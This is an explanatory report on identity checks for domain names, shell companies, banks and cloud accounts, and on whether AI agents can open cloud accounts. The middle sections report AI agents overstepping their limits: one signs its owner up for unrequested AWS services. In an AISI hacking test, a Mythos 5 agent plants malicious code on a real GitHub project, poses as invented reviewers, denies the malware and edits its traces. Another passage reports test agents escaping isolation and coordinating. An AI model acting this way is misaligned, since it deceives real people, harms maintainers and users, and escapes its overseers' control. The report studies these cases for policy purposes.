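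A fraudster targeting Danish shoppers has a reason to prefer a Danish domain name, just as someone posing as a Japanese voter on WhatsApp needs a Japanese phone number. Moving to .com would make the fraudster's shop less convincing, but a spammer with thousands of disposable domains would lose little by switching. Cloud customers are more like the spammer, because a rented server can usually do the same work from another country.

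Registrars can also remove fake shops without checking customers' identities. In the Netherlands, researchers used software to find fake shops and notified the registrars, which took down 4,455, according to Moura. This spares honest customers paperwork, but each shop can operate until somebody finds it, and its owner can then register another domain name.

### Where phishers buy their names

The Chinese and Danish cases each involve one registry, while *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared many sellers. ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, funded the research. The study covered 14,474 domain names that criminals had registered for phishing (impersonating a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money) and that appeared on blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024.

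The researchers counted the phishing names for 1,066 combinations of a registrar and a domain ending, and used a statistical model to relate the counts to 14 features of each combination. Each feature multiplies the expected count. For example, checking an email address or phone number before purchase had a coefficient of −1.21, which multiplies the expected count by e^−1.21, or about 0.30. Registrars that did this therefore had about 70% fewer phishing names than otherwise similar registrars.

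| Feature | Difference in phishing names |
|---|---|
| Software can register names or open accounts automatically | +401% |
| Discount larger by one dollar | +49% |
| Price lower by one dollar | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who can register | −63% |
| Email or phone checked before purchase | −70% |
| Free security certificate | −81% |

Some of these associations are unlikely to be causal. A free security certificate makes a phishing site look more trustworthy, so it is hard to see why it would deter phishers, or why they would care so much more about a dollar's discount than about a regular price that is a dollar lower. Registrars that offer certificates or discounts probably differ from others in ways the model didn't capture. For instance, the 14 features don't include a registrar's size, and large registrars tend to have more domain names of every kind.

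A second model partly deals with this by comparing the phishing names with about 15,400 legitimate ones. Restrictions on who could register lowered the odds that a name was malicious by 19%, and each dollar of discount raised them by 1.3%. Both differences are in the same direction as in the first model but much smaller. The restrictions may also deter honest customers, which would make them less useful than they appear in the first model.

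Only six of the 31 registrars in the study checked that a phone number worked, so phishers who wanted to avoid the check had many other registrars to choose from. Even if phone and email checks keep phishers away from the registrars that use them, the study can't show what would happen if every registrar had to use them. Nosyk and colleagues expect that if strict identity rules applied everywhere, some criminals would use stolen identities or break into legitimate websites instead.

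A registrar also has little commercial reason to be strict. It earns money from every name it sells, while other people bear the losses from phishing. CircleID's *Cybercriminals Are Driving Significant Domain Name Market Demand* calls this a "negative externality", a cost that a business imposes on others. A registrar that turned phishers away would lose the sales to its competitors.

### Do companies ask for identification?

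Firms that set up companies for other people have a similar conflict of interest. Their customers sometimes want a shell company, which does no real business but can hold a bank account. Criminals use shell companies to hide money, so international rules require the firms to identify each company's real owner.

To find out whether firms that set up companies check their customers' identities, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and emailed nearly 3,800 firms in more than 170 countries and territories. Each consultant wanted a company and some confidentiality, and asked which identity documents the firm needed. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team made 7,146 approaches in 2010 and 2011 and received 2,781 replies. About 27% of the replies were refusals. Firms asked for a certified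 copy of an identity document in another 25%, accepted an uncertified copy in 26%, and asked for no identification in 22%.

Firms in wealthy countries did worse at identifying customers than firms in the offshore tax havens that wealthy governments often criticise. A customer would have had to approach more than 25 offshore firms, on average, to get an offer without showing identification, but only about ten firms in the OECD (mostly rich countries). In the United States, firms offered to do business in 336 replies and asked for no documents in 274 of them (82%).

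The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. By then many governments had introduced stricter rules on company ownership, but the share of approaches that led to an offer without identification had risen slightly, from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a request for certified identification had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds covered different sets of firms, so compliance may not actually have worsened, but there is no sign that it improved.

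Some of the new rules may have required too little. Britain, for example, set up a public register of companies' real owners but didn't require proof of what people entered. One entry named Jesus Christ as an owner and gave his country of residence as "Heaven".

These experiments counted offers, not finished companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. A firm that asked for a scanned passport might also have accepted a forged one. The figures therefore measure how often firms attempted a check, and are little evidence of how often a check would have caught a criminal.

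In *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman report that mentioning international law in the email had no significant effect on compliance, while offering to pay extra made firms less likely to comply. Supervision may matter more, since EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* concludes that compliance seems to depend heavily on how closely governments regulate and audit the firms. That could explain why the offshore firms did better, as larger countries had pressed those jurisdictions to tighten their rules.

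### Banks follow a routine

Banks are under much closer supervision, and regulators have fined some of them billions of dollars for helping customers launder money. Banks are also required to check riskier customers more closely. To test whether they do, the same three researchers registered real shell companies in countries with very different reputations and asked about 5,000 banks for accounts. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) reports 15,563 approaches and a reply rate of 22.7%.

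Banks treated a company from Bangladesh or Papua New Guinea, which have a reputation for corruption, much like one from Australia or New Zealand. A company's turnover didn't matter either, even when it rose from $500,000 to $30 million. Most of the 116 scholars whom the researchers had asked for predictions expected banks to respond strongly to risk. Links to Pakistan, which the researchers used to suggest a risk of terrorist financing, and requests for secrecy led to more refusals, but banks that were willing to open an account didn't ask for more evidence than usual.

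Many of the banks that asked for identification could also have received the wrong person's documents. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that about a third of the replies asking for documents didn't specify that the documents had to identify the company's real owner. A bank might therefore have checked the passport of an employee or a hired representative without learning who controlled the money.

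A bank's failure to reply to a suspicious email is hard to interpret, because ignoring the customer in effect turns them away. But about 75% of banks had also ignored an earlier, harmless enquiry, so most of the failures to reply probably had nothing to do with risk.

*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the published version of the study, suggests that banks process applications by standard routines rather than assessing each customer. If so, requiring companies to use their judgement may produce another form for everyone to fill in. The Danish registry partly avoided this by attaching a specific consequence to each level of risk, such as withholding the name until the applicant's documents arrived.

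### India's rule for cloud companies

In April 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies, sellers of virtual servers and VPN companies to record who their customers were. Its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require them to keep, for at least five years after a customer leaves, the customer's "validated" name, address and contact number, reasons for using the service and assigned network addresses. The order doesn't say how a cloud company should validate a name.

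A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to 100,000 rupees, then about $1,300, and the person responsible can be jailed for up to a year. Biyani, Robachevsky and Waghre (2022), in *Internet Impact Brief*, criticised the order for threatening VPN companies that promise not to keep records, and noted that India had no data protection law at the time.

Several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark, soon announced that they would remove their servers from India. The government then gave VPN and cloud companies three more months to comply, until 25 September 2022, according to Lele's *Cert-In extends deadline for VPN cybersecurity norms till Sept 25* (2022). The VPN companies continued to serve Indian customers. NordVPN said in *What CERT-in wants* that, apart from the closure of its servers, its service in India would continue as usual. ExpressVPN still offered Indian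 network addresses through servers in Singapore and Britain, according to The Hacker News' *ExpressVPN Removes Servers in India After Refusing to Comply with Government Order* (2022).

The VPN companies' departures from India show how easily an internet company can keep serving a country from outside it. They don't show that cloud companies in general would leave a country to avoid identifying their customers. VPN companies had an unusually strong reason to leave, because many of their customers pay for privacy, and a cloud company with large data centres in India and many Indian business customers would lose far more by leaving.

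Nobody seems to have published measurements of whether the order reduced abuse. The official count of cyber incidents, 1.4 million in 2021, is a poor guide because the same order required companies to report incidents within six hours. Better reporting could make the total rise even if criminals were finding it harder to rent servers.

### Why some rules only moved the abuse

The Chinese and Danish registries had the power to refuse a domain name, so the sellers under them couldn't quietly ignore the rule. That may be why suspicious registrations fell so quickly in both countries. Company-formation rules rely on thousands of separate firms, and each can earn a fee by not asking questions. SIM card registration in India seems to have the same weakness, since dishonest phone agents have been arrested there.

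When many firms sell the same thing, an identification rule needs almost complete compliance to make a noticeable difference to a determined customer. Even if only one email in a hundred led to an offer without identification, a program could send a hundred emails in a few minutes. The proposed US rule for cloud providers would have the same problem if small providers and resellers didn't comply.

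Covert tests are a practical way for a regulator to find firms that don't comply. Three academics and their assistants tested thousands of firms by email, twice, and a regulator could do the same and follow up with penalties. Large fines after a scandal have evidently not been enough to make banks examine risky customers closely, perhaps because an employee who opens an ordinary-looking account has little reason to expect anyone to check it.

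A rule that applies only to new customers leaves abusers with the accounts they already have. Taking those accounts away can hurt them more than a new signup check. In 2010 the American registrar eNom agreed to act against illegal online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues had spam data that included 1,223 pharmacy domain names sold by eNom. They found that eNom disabled 825 of these and that customers moved another 151 to other registrars, including 100 to the same competitor within three days. Losing the disabled names hurt the spammers, but eNom had sold only 9% of the pharmacy names that the researchers found, and it could not act against most of the others.

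## Can AI agents open cloud accounts today?

AI agents can open cloud accounts for their owners, and some providers have redesigned signup to help them. Cloudflare lets an agent open an account for anyone who has logged in to Stripe, and also offers temporary accounts that need no signup. Agents have also opened accounts without permission. In a British government test in July 2026, one invented several people and used false GitHub accounts to try to deceive a real programmer. But GitHub accounts are free, and there seems to be no public record of an agent opening a paid cloud account without permission.

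### Signing up through Stripe

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced a system, designed with Stripe, that lets AI agents open Cloudflare accounts. The agent's owner logs in to Stripe and tells the agent what to build, and the agent chooses the services it needs from a catalogue. If it chooses Cloudflare, Stripe vouches for the owner's identity, and Cloudflare looks for an existing account under the same email address. If there is one, the owner has to give the agent permission to use it. Otherwise, Cloudflare automatically opens an account and gives the agent credentials. The agent can then buy a subscription, register a domain name and put a finished website online.

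InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four steps that a person still has to do: log in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms of service, set up payment, and decide whether to adopt the agent's code changes. The decision about code isn't part of signup, and anyone with a card on file at Stripe can skip the payment step. A regular Stripe user may therefore only have to accept the terms.

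Stripe gives Cloudflare a payment token instead of the card number and, by default, limits the agent to $100 a month per provider. Banna reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that the system has grown to 49 providers. If all of them charge for something, an agent could spend up to $4,900 a month without exceeding any default limit. Owners can now set their own limit for each provider.

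A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong thing. A viewer quoted by InfoQ noticed that the agent in Cloudflare's published demonstration video made a cheap mistake, registering superseal.cc when the prompt asked for the domain name superseal.club.

Accounts opened this way are delegated accounts, since an identified person has logged in, accepted the terms and agreed to pay. That person may still know little about the accounts. Cloudflare presents it as an advantage that users don't need to know which services exist or who provides them. An owner who asks for a website may first learn that a particular company is involved when its terms appear on the screen. Many people accept terms without reading them, so acceptance is weak evidence that the owner wanted an account with that company.

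### Accounts that last an hour

Cloudflare has since dropped the signup requirement for short jobs. In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque call ordinary signup "a hard stop" for an agent working unattended in the background. When such an agent tries to publish a program, Cloudflare's software now tells it that a temporary account is available. The agent then has 60 minutes to publish the program, test it and publish new versions. It also receives a link that a person can use to sign up or log in and keep the account, including any databases. If nobody uses the link in time, Cloudflare deletes the account.

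Until someone uses the link, Cloudflare doesn't know who the customer is. It can't tell an agent whose owner asked for a website from one acting without instructions, because neither has to prove anything. In effect, Cloudflare already lets agents open temporary accounts on their own.

The time limit prevents an agent from using a temporary account for long, but some kinds of harm take less than an hour. A fake login page, for example, only has to stay online until its targets have clicked the link. The limit's effect also depends on how many temporary accounts an agent can open in succession, a number the announcement doesn't include.

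Cloudflare has a commercial reason to accept some risk. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that an agent that gets stuck at signup "may choose to deploy elsewhere". Domain registrars face the same pressure, and other providers also want agents' business. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) reports that the chief executive of AWS told the company's annual conference in December that "the agent is an important new customer".

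### What Claude Code did at AWS

In May, InfoQ reported that AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all still needed a person to create an account. On 24 November, Rohini Gaonkar, an AWS employee, published a post titled "I Let Claude Code Create My AWS Account". Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

*Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026) summarises the process as "five steps, one approval". The user asks Claude Code to set up AWS, and the agent starts AWS's new signup process. AWS creates the account and sends temporary credentials to the agent, which starts building. Gaonkar's account did not require a card until the upgrade, which was optional.

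Ganglani's five steps leave out several things that AWS asks for in the new signup. According to AWS, the customer logs in with a Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon account, enters a name, types in a code sent by email, chooses a password and gives contact details. Other AWS instructions also make it doubtful that an agent can sign up by itself. AWS's *Getting started*, a guide to its tools for agents, says that users need an AWS account and that an agent without credentials can only search the documentation and look up skills (sets of instructions for particular tasks). Another AWS page says that nobody can create a standalone account from the command line or through its API.

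Most likely, Claude Code started the signup and collected the credentials at the end, while Gaonkar logged in and filled in the form. The post therefore shows that an agent can start an AWS signup and take over the finished account, but it is weak evidence that an agent can complete the signup alone. AWS is still introducing the new signup, so its instructions may also be out of date.

The customer could have less to do during signup even if AWS changes nothing. If the customer's browser is already signed in to Google, AWS uses that Google account. If the customer has also let an agent control the browser and read their email, the agent might be able to handle the login and the emailed code.

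AWS's *Connect an AI coding tool* says that customers are responsible for anything an agent does on their behalf, including the charges it runs up. The agent's access lasts 12 hours at a time, but AWS can renew it for 90 days without any action by the owner. After that, someone has to approve it again in a browser.

Ownership can be less clear when the agent that opens the account belongs to an employee. Ganglani points out that an account opened this way starts outside the employer's AWS organisation, the group of accounts that a company manages together. The employee may have authorised the account even though the company hasn't. Security staff may not know that it exists, and the company's usual spending controls won't apply. AWS's *Compare sign-up options* shows that the new signup offers an optional spending limit, which the older one lacks.

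A company that already uses AWS can let agents open accounts more easily. Anyone signed in to the organisation's main account, including an agent, can create further accounts with a command. AWS already knows the company, so these are delegated accounts if the company has approved them. If an agent creates one without approval, a check on new customers won't catch it, because no new customer is signing up.

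| Route | Who vouches for the customer | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare through Stripe | Stripe | Log in to Stripe, accept the terms, add a card if there isn't one |
| Temporary Cloudflare account | Nobody | Nothing, unless they want to keep the account |
| AWS's new signup | Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon | Probably log in and fill in the form |
| Extra account in an AWS organisation | The company that owns the organisation | Give the agent access to the main account |

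### Trusting another company's login

Using a login from another company gives customers one less set of credentials to manage. In March, AWS began accepting GitHub and Amazon logins for its personal profiles (AWS, 2026). It had accepted only Google and Apple before. The new signup creates one of these profiles for each customer and accepts the same four logins.

A GitHub login shows AWS that the applicant controls a GitHub account. How strongly it suggests that the applicant is a real person depends on what GitHub checked when the account was opened, perhaps years ago. If a provider accepts four logins and treats them alike, a fraudster can use whichever is easiest to get. Suppose, with invented prices, that a fake Google account costs $2 and a fake GitHub account costs 20 cents. The login requirement then adds 20 cents to the cost of a fake AWS account. If Google made its checks so strict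 that a fake account cost $10, AWS would gain nothing as long as a fake GitHub account still cost 20 cents.

AWS adds checks of its own, but some of them overlap with the login. It emails a code to the address associated with the login, and someone who has opened a Google account with a Gmail address can already read that mailbox, so the code mostly repeats the login check. The contact details are self-reported. The card hold is therefore the most independent check, but AWS doesn't always ask for a card.

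A login is better evidence when the account behind it has a long history. A fraudster can't quickly produce a Google account that somebody has used every day for ten years, though they can steal or buy one. AWS can benefit from this only if it knows the account's age, which it doesn't mention in its signup instructions. The cloud provider also needs to hear about later problems. If GitHub bans an account for abuse, AWS may go on serving the same customer unless the two companies share that information.

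Stripe may be better able to vouch for customers than a company that only provides a login, because it also sees how they pay. But Cloudflare says "any platform with signed-in users" can take Stripe's role, such as a company that makes a coding agent. Such a company might know little more about its users than their email addresses. Cloudflare asks interested platforms to get in touch, so it presumably decides which ones to trust, but its announcement sets no minimum for what they must check.

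Relying on one company also makes each of its decisions more consequential. Someone who deceives Stripe once could get accounts at 49 providers. If Stripe discovers the fraud, it could cut off that person's payments at all 49. An honest customer whom Stripe wrongly suspects might also lose access to all 49.

Customers can also find it hard to separate the linked accounts later. Under an earlier arrangement, the hosting company Fly.io opened accounts for its customers at Sentry, a service that tracks software errors. A developer quoted by InfoQ complained that customers could reach those accounts only through Fly.io and couldn't move them elsewhere.

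Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software, Adds Credit Card Checkout* that American customers can now buy some of the software on AWS Marketplace without a cloud account, using a card and either an email address or another company's login. AWS announced at the same time that agents can buy software there. An agent that needs only a particular program may therefore not have to sign up for AWS.

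### When an agent does more than its owner asked

All of these routes assume the agent does what its owner wants. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes a case where it didn't. Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested, and Posta wasn't sure what else it had changed.

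This is one person's experience, and it involved extra services, which an existing customer can add without opening another account. But if the agent used Posta's own login, an identity check would not have helped, because only Posta knew that he hadn't asked for the services.

If an agent opens an account in its owner's name, the provider can at least contact the owner. An agent that invents a customer would be more troubling. The best evidence on this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

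### False identities on GitHub

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills that went wrong between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI asked agents to find data hidden in a simulated computer network, and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the real internet that AISI had not approved, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

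In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent found a public software project on GitHub and seems to have mistakenly thought it was connected to the task. The agent decided to add malicious code to the project, which required a maintainer's approval. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the agent opened a GitHub account and proposed the change. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then posed as another person, using a second GitHub account, and said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to AISI's summary of the model's reasoning, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the review would look independent.

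The agent also emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. After the public warning, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting another identity.

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had left behind. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts, so they didn't have to pass the GitHub signup checks that an earlier agent had already passed. People who buy fake accounts avoid signup checks in much the same way, but here nobody paid and no person arranged the handover.

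GitHub's signup checks didn't prevent any of this. The agent had trouble with some of GitHub's restrictions but still got working accounts. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it in an isolated environment and found what it did. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of their systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI then told GitHub, which confirmed that some of the activity had broken its rules and helped remove what the agents had left.

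AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". GitHub might have noticed the accounts eventually, but the agent had already used them to argue its case before anyone reported them.

### How much the incident proves

AISI designed the test to measure the most the models could do. It gave them open access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block help with hacking. In some runs, it also gave the agents wrong instructions that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. Nobody told the agents to leave real people alone. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets under these conditions.

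In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier read the exact instructions and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. One of his readers quotes a line that told the agents not to give up if their first approach failed. Loopholes and bad instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because AISI says some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

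The numbers give only a rough idea of how often this might happen. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and, by subtraction, acted without permission in nine of them, or 21%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was one run in 35. AISI says most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and some later agents used accounts and messages that an earlier one had left. The nine runs are therefore not nine independent decisions to break out of the exercise. Also, not every unsanctioned action involved opening an account.

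AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed that everything was part of a fictional test. This uncertainty matters a great deal for judging the model's character but less for judging signup checks, because GitHub received the same application whatever the agent believed.

The missing filters also explain the false accounts less well than they explain the malicious code. They are meant to block cyberattacks, and a filter that detects malware might not stop a model from filling in a signup form. Training might make a model refuse to invent a person, as some models refuse to solve CAPTCHAs. But Mythos 5 had been through its developer's ordinary alignment training, and AISI had assumed that models with such training didn't need to be told not to deceive people.

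### From a free account to a paid one

Software could already open GitHub accounts before this incident, as the PurpleUrchin cryptocurrency miners showed in 2022. The miners had written their software to get those accounts, whereas the agent at AISI decided that it needed accounts, though nobody there wanted them. One or two were enough, so a higher price for bulk signups would hardly have mattered.

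The evidence on paid cloud accounts covers only agents that had an owner's help. Cloudflare has shown that an agent can open an account and buy services once a person has logged in to Stripe, accepted the terms and provided a card. Gaonkar's post shows something similar for a free AWS account, though the person probably had to do more work. AISI's public summary mentions no attempt to rent a server or pay for anything. An agent without an owner's card would have to get one, and a GitHub signup doesn't show whether it could.

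Free cloud accounts fall somewhere between the two. AWS now accepts a GitHub login as the first step of signup, and AISI's agent had GitHub accounts in false names. It might still have been unable to open an AWS account, because AWS might have asked for a card, flagged the connection as suspicious, or refused it the new signup, which only some customers can use. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, although AWS could run one on its own signup page without putting outsiders at risk.

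An agent may not need a false identity to open a paid account that nobody authorised. An owner who has logged in to Stripe and saved a card has already completed most of the steps that require a person. If the agent then chose a provider the owner had never considered, the main obstacle would be the terms of service, which an agent with control of the owner's computer might also be able to accept. The owner might not find out until the bill arrived, and it could be as little as a few dollars, with a default limit of $100 a month.

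## Could cloud providers be made to refuse accounts that AI agents open for themselves?

A government could order cloud providers to refuse any account that no identified person or company has authorised. Providers would struggle to obey, because an agent acting alone can look just like one acting for its owner. No country seems to have such a rule. The closest model is a US proposal from 2024, which would require providers to identify their foreign customers but not to check whether those customers had agreed to the account. Signed permission from an agent's owner would be better evidence, but requiring it would be less effective against agents willing to invent an owner.

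### Three ways to word the rule

The simplest rule would be to refuse every signup that software performs. Providers could try to enforce it with the behavioural tests they already use against bots. But the rule would also block delegated accounts, including all those that agents now open at Cloudflare through Stripe. Owners could easily get around it by filling in the form themselves and giving the agent the password.

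Under a second version, the provider would refuse any account, whoever filled in the form, unless it had identified the person or company behind the account. A third would also require evidence that this person or company had authorised that particular account. The table shows what a provider would do under each version if it knew all the facts.

| Who opens the account | No software | Identified customer | Identified customer who gave permission |
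|---|---|---|---|
| An agent whose owner told it to | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| An agent using its owner's saved card without being told to | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| An agent posing as an invented person | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A stranger whom an agent has paid to sign up | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Only the third version separates delegated accounts from self-opened ones. It still allows the paid stranger, who has a real name and did agree. To prevent this, lawmakers could require the named person to control the agent, but providers can't easily check that at signup.

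The third version also depends on what counts as permission. Suppose an owner tells an agent to build a website and buy whatever it needs, and the agent opens accounts with three companies the owner has never heard of. If the general instruction counts as permission, an agent can justify almost any account, but if the owner has to approve each one, the agent can't finish the job while the owner is asleep.

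Lawmakers would also have to decide how much a provider must know before it can be punished. If the law punished providers only for knowingly accepting accounts that AI agents open for themselves, they would have a reason not to ask questions. Requiring proof of permission for every account would avoid this, but millions of ordinary customers would have to supply it. It would also end Cloudflare's anonymous one-hour accounts unless lawmakers exempted them.

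### The Commerce Department's proposal

The closest legal model is a US proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published it on 29 January 2024, mainly to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers.

The proposal covers US companies that rent out processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run their own software. It also covers free trials, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which reproduces the text. The law firm Fenwick warned in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the definition would also cover proxy services and companies that help browsers find websites.

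A provider would first have to determine whether a customer was a "U.S. person", a term that includes anyone located in the United States. If the customer were a business, the provider would also have to check its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control of it or owns at least 25%. If all of them were U.S. persons, the rest of the rule wouldn't apply.

For any other customer, the provider would have to collect these details before opening the account:

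- name and address, including where the customer will use the service
- means and source of payment, such as a card number or digital currency wallet
- email address and telephone number
- the network addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account

The provider would then verify the customer's identity using documents, other methods, or both, until it had "a reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It could choose its own documents and methods, so one provider might read passport chips while another compared names with a commercial database. It would also need a procedure for customers it couldn't identify, and could let customers use a restricted account while it was still checking them. Each year it would report to the Commerce Department how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified.

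A provider could avoid most of these duties by running an approved programme to detect and deter abuse. The programme would look for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or unusual activity, and respond by contacting the customer, restricting payment methods or closing the account. Several organisations preferred this approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby group, argued that good security practices would work better than identification. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) also saw downsides to identification, but wanted the government to specify what an approved programme must contain and to give providers a fair hearing before withdrawing approval.

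The proposal comes close to the second version of the rule when applied to AI agents. It defines a customer as an individual or entity, and an individual as a natural person, so a provider couldn't record an agent as the customer. But it would let an agent complete the form, and it doesn't require a provider to confirm that the named customer wanted the account.

The exception for Americans is a larger gap. A provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" when someone claimed to be a US person, but an agent that passed as a fictional American would avoid the other requirements. A rule against accounts that agents open for themselves would therefore have to cover Americans too, making it far more expensive and more intrusive.

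The proposal seems to have stalled. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the public consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The rule relied on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025, but the 2021 order on identifying cloud customers still appears in a Federal Register notice extending the national emergency over cyberattacks beyond 1 April 2026. The Commerce Department could therefore probably still finish the identification part.

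### What Congress has considered since

A more recent bill would make it harder for some companies to refuse agents. On 21 July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would give people the right to have an AI agent act for them on large online platforms. The draft set the threshold for a large platform at 50 million US customers or subscribers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Biometric Update reports that the bill would bar platforms from changing their interfaces or terms of use to unreasonably block authorised agents.

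The bill would also help platforms recognise those agents. CyberScoop describes the draft as a way to "establish human ownership" of agents. Companies that supply agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which could remove them from the register. NIST would choose or develop standards for proving that a user had given an agent permission, and for withdrawing that permission.

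The AI AGENT Act probably wouldn't apply to most cloud accounts, because it concerns consumer services such as shopping, social media and personal finance. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally commit its user to something, or who pays when an agent with valid credentials does something its user never authorised. The bill is also written for agents that use a separate entrance built for them, and doesn't address those that control a user's browser and appear to be the user. It was still before a Senate committee when the firm wrote.

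Other proposals concern foreign access to powerful chips. A January 2026 draft by Representative Josh Gottheimer, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have made cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. In June, Gottheimer and Representative John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. A press release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), describes the bill as letting providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, but Moolenaar says in it that the bill will require them to verify users. Neither the draft nor the press release mentions accounts opened by AI agents.

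### Why one account is different

If a service doubled the price of a usable account from $6.69 to $13.38, someone opening 10,000 accounts would pay another $66,900, but an agent opening one account would pay only another $6.69.

A single account also has no links to other accounts for the service to find.

For an agent like this, the number of attempts matters more than the price. One document product in the US government's 2025 tests accepted 13.8% of fakes. If attempts were independent, ten would give a 77% chance of getting at least one fake accepted. With Microblink's product, which accepted 0.88%, the chance would be 8.5% after ten attempts and 59% after a hundred. A provider can limit attempts, but an agent it turns away can apply elsewhere. Unless providers share information about failed applicants, the next one won't know about the earlier rejections.

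This argument has limits, because an agent acting without permission may have none of the money, suppliers and time that a fraud business has. Without a way to pay, it could not buy a $7 account. Its owner or developer may also notice what it is doing before it finds a check it can pass.

An agent may also need several accounts if providers keep closing them, and several agents may want accounts at the same time. Davis Wright Tremaine describes how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. The evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 of them had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack. If 1,200 agents each tried to open a cloud account, the signups would look much like a fraudster's bulk order, and ordinary defences would have a better chance of catching them.

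Checks that require a physical act should be harder for a lone agent than checks it can pay to get past. A provider could post a code to a street address or ask the customer to visit an office, but either would delay honest customers by days, and the agent could still find somebody to help.

### Why most flagged customers would be innocent

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 signups, 1,000 of them from agents acting without permission. Its test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented, and no published test does this well at telling accounts that agents open for themselves from accounts that people asked them to open.

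| | Signups | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Self-opened | 1,000 | 900 |
| All others | 999,000 | 19,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,880 |

Only 4.3% of the flags are correct. If the provider refused everyone the test flagged, it would turn away 22 legitimate customers for every self-opened account it stopped, and 100 self-opened accounts would still get through. For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,100 legitimate customers.

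Nobody knows how common self-opened accounts are. If there were only ten in a million signups, the same test would catch nine of them and flag about 20,000 legitimate customers, so only about one flag in 2,200 would be correct.

A provider could use the test to decide whom to question instead of whom to refuse. Suppose it asks all 20,880 flagged customers to show who authorised the account, and 5% of the legitimate ones can't. It then refuses 999 legitimate customers. If none of the 900 self-opened accounts has convincing evidence, 47% of the refusals are correct. If half have it, only 31% are. Asking everyone for the same proof would refuse 49,950 legitimate customers.

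However, questioning the flagged customers would take the provider's staff 3,480 hours at ten minutes per case, nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Software could review the evidence faster, but the provider would then be relying on it to judge documents that another program may have forged.

A test that only detects software would do much worse. If 100,000 of the million signups came from agents acting for customers and the test flagged 90% of all agents, those signups alone would produce 90,000 flags. Fewer than 1% of all flags would be for accounts that agents opened for themselves.

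### Identifying the customer

Providers could ask for proof that a customer is legitimate instead of trying to detect agents. The most direct way is to check a person's identity document and a live picture of their face for every account. The provider would then have a name for every account, whether a person or software filled in the form. But the check would also turn away many honest people, since the best of five products in the largest US study rejected 10.5% of participants. Passing it also doesn't show that the person still controls the account, or that an agent didn't pay them to help.

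A provider could let anyone open a small account and require a verified person only when spending or computing power passed a set level, which would spare most customers the check. This makes sense if the main worry is an agent that rents enough advanced chips to run a large AI model. It would do less to stop an agent from hosting a fake login page, which takes hardly any computing power.

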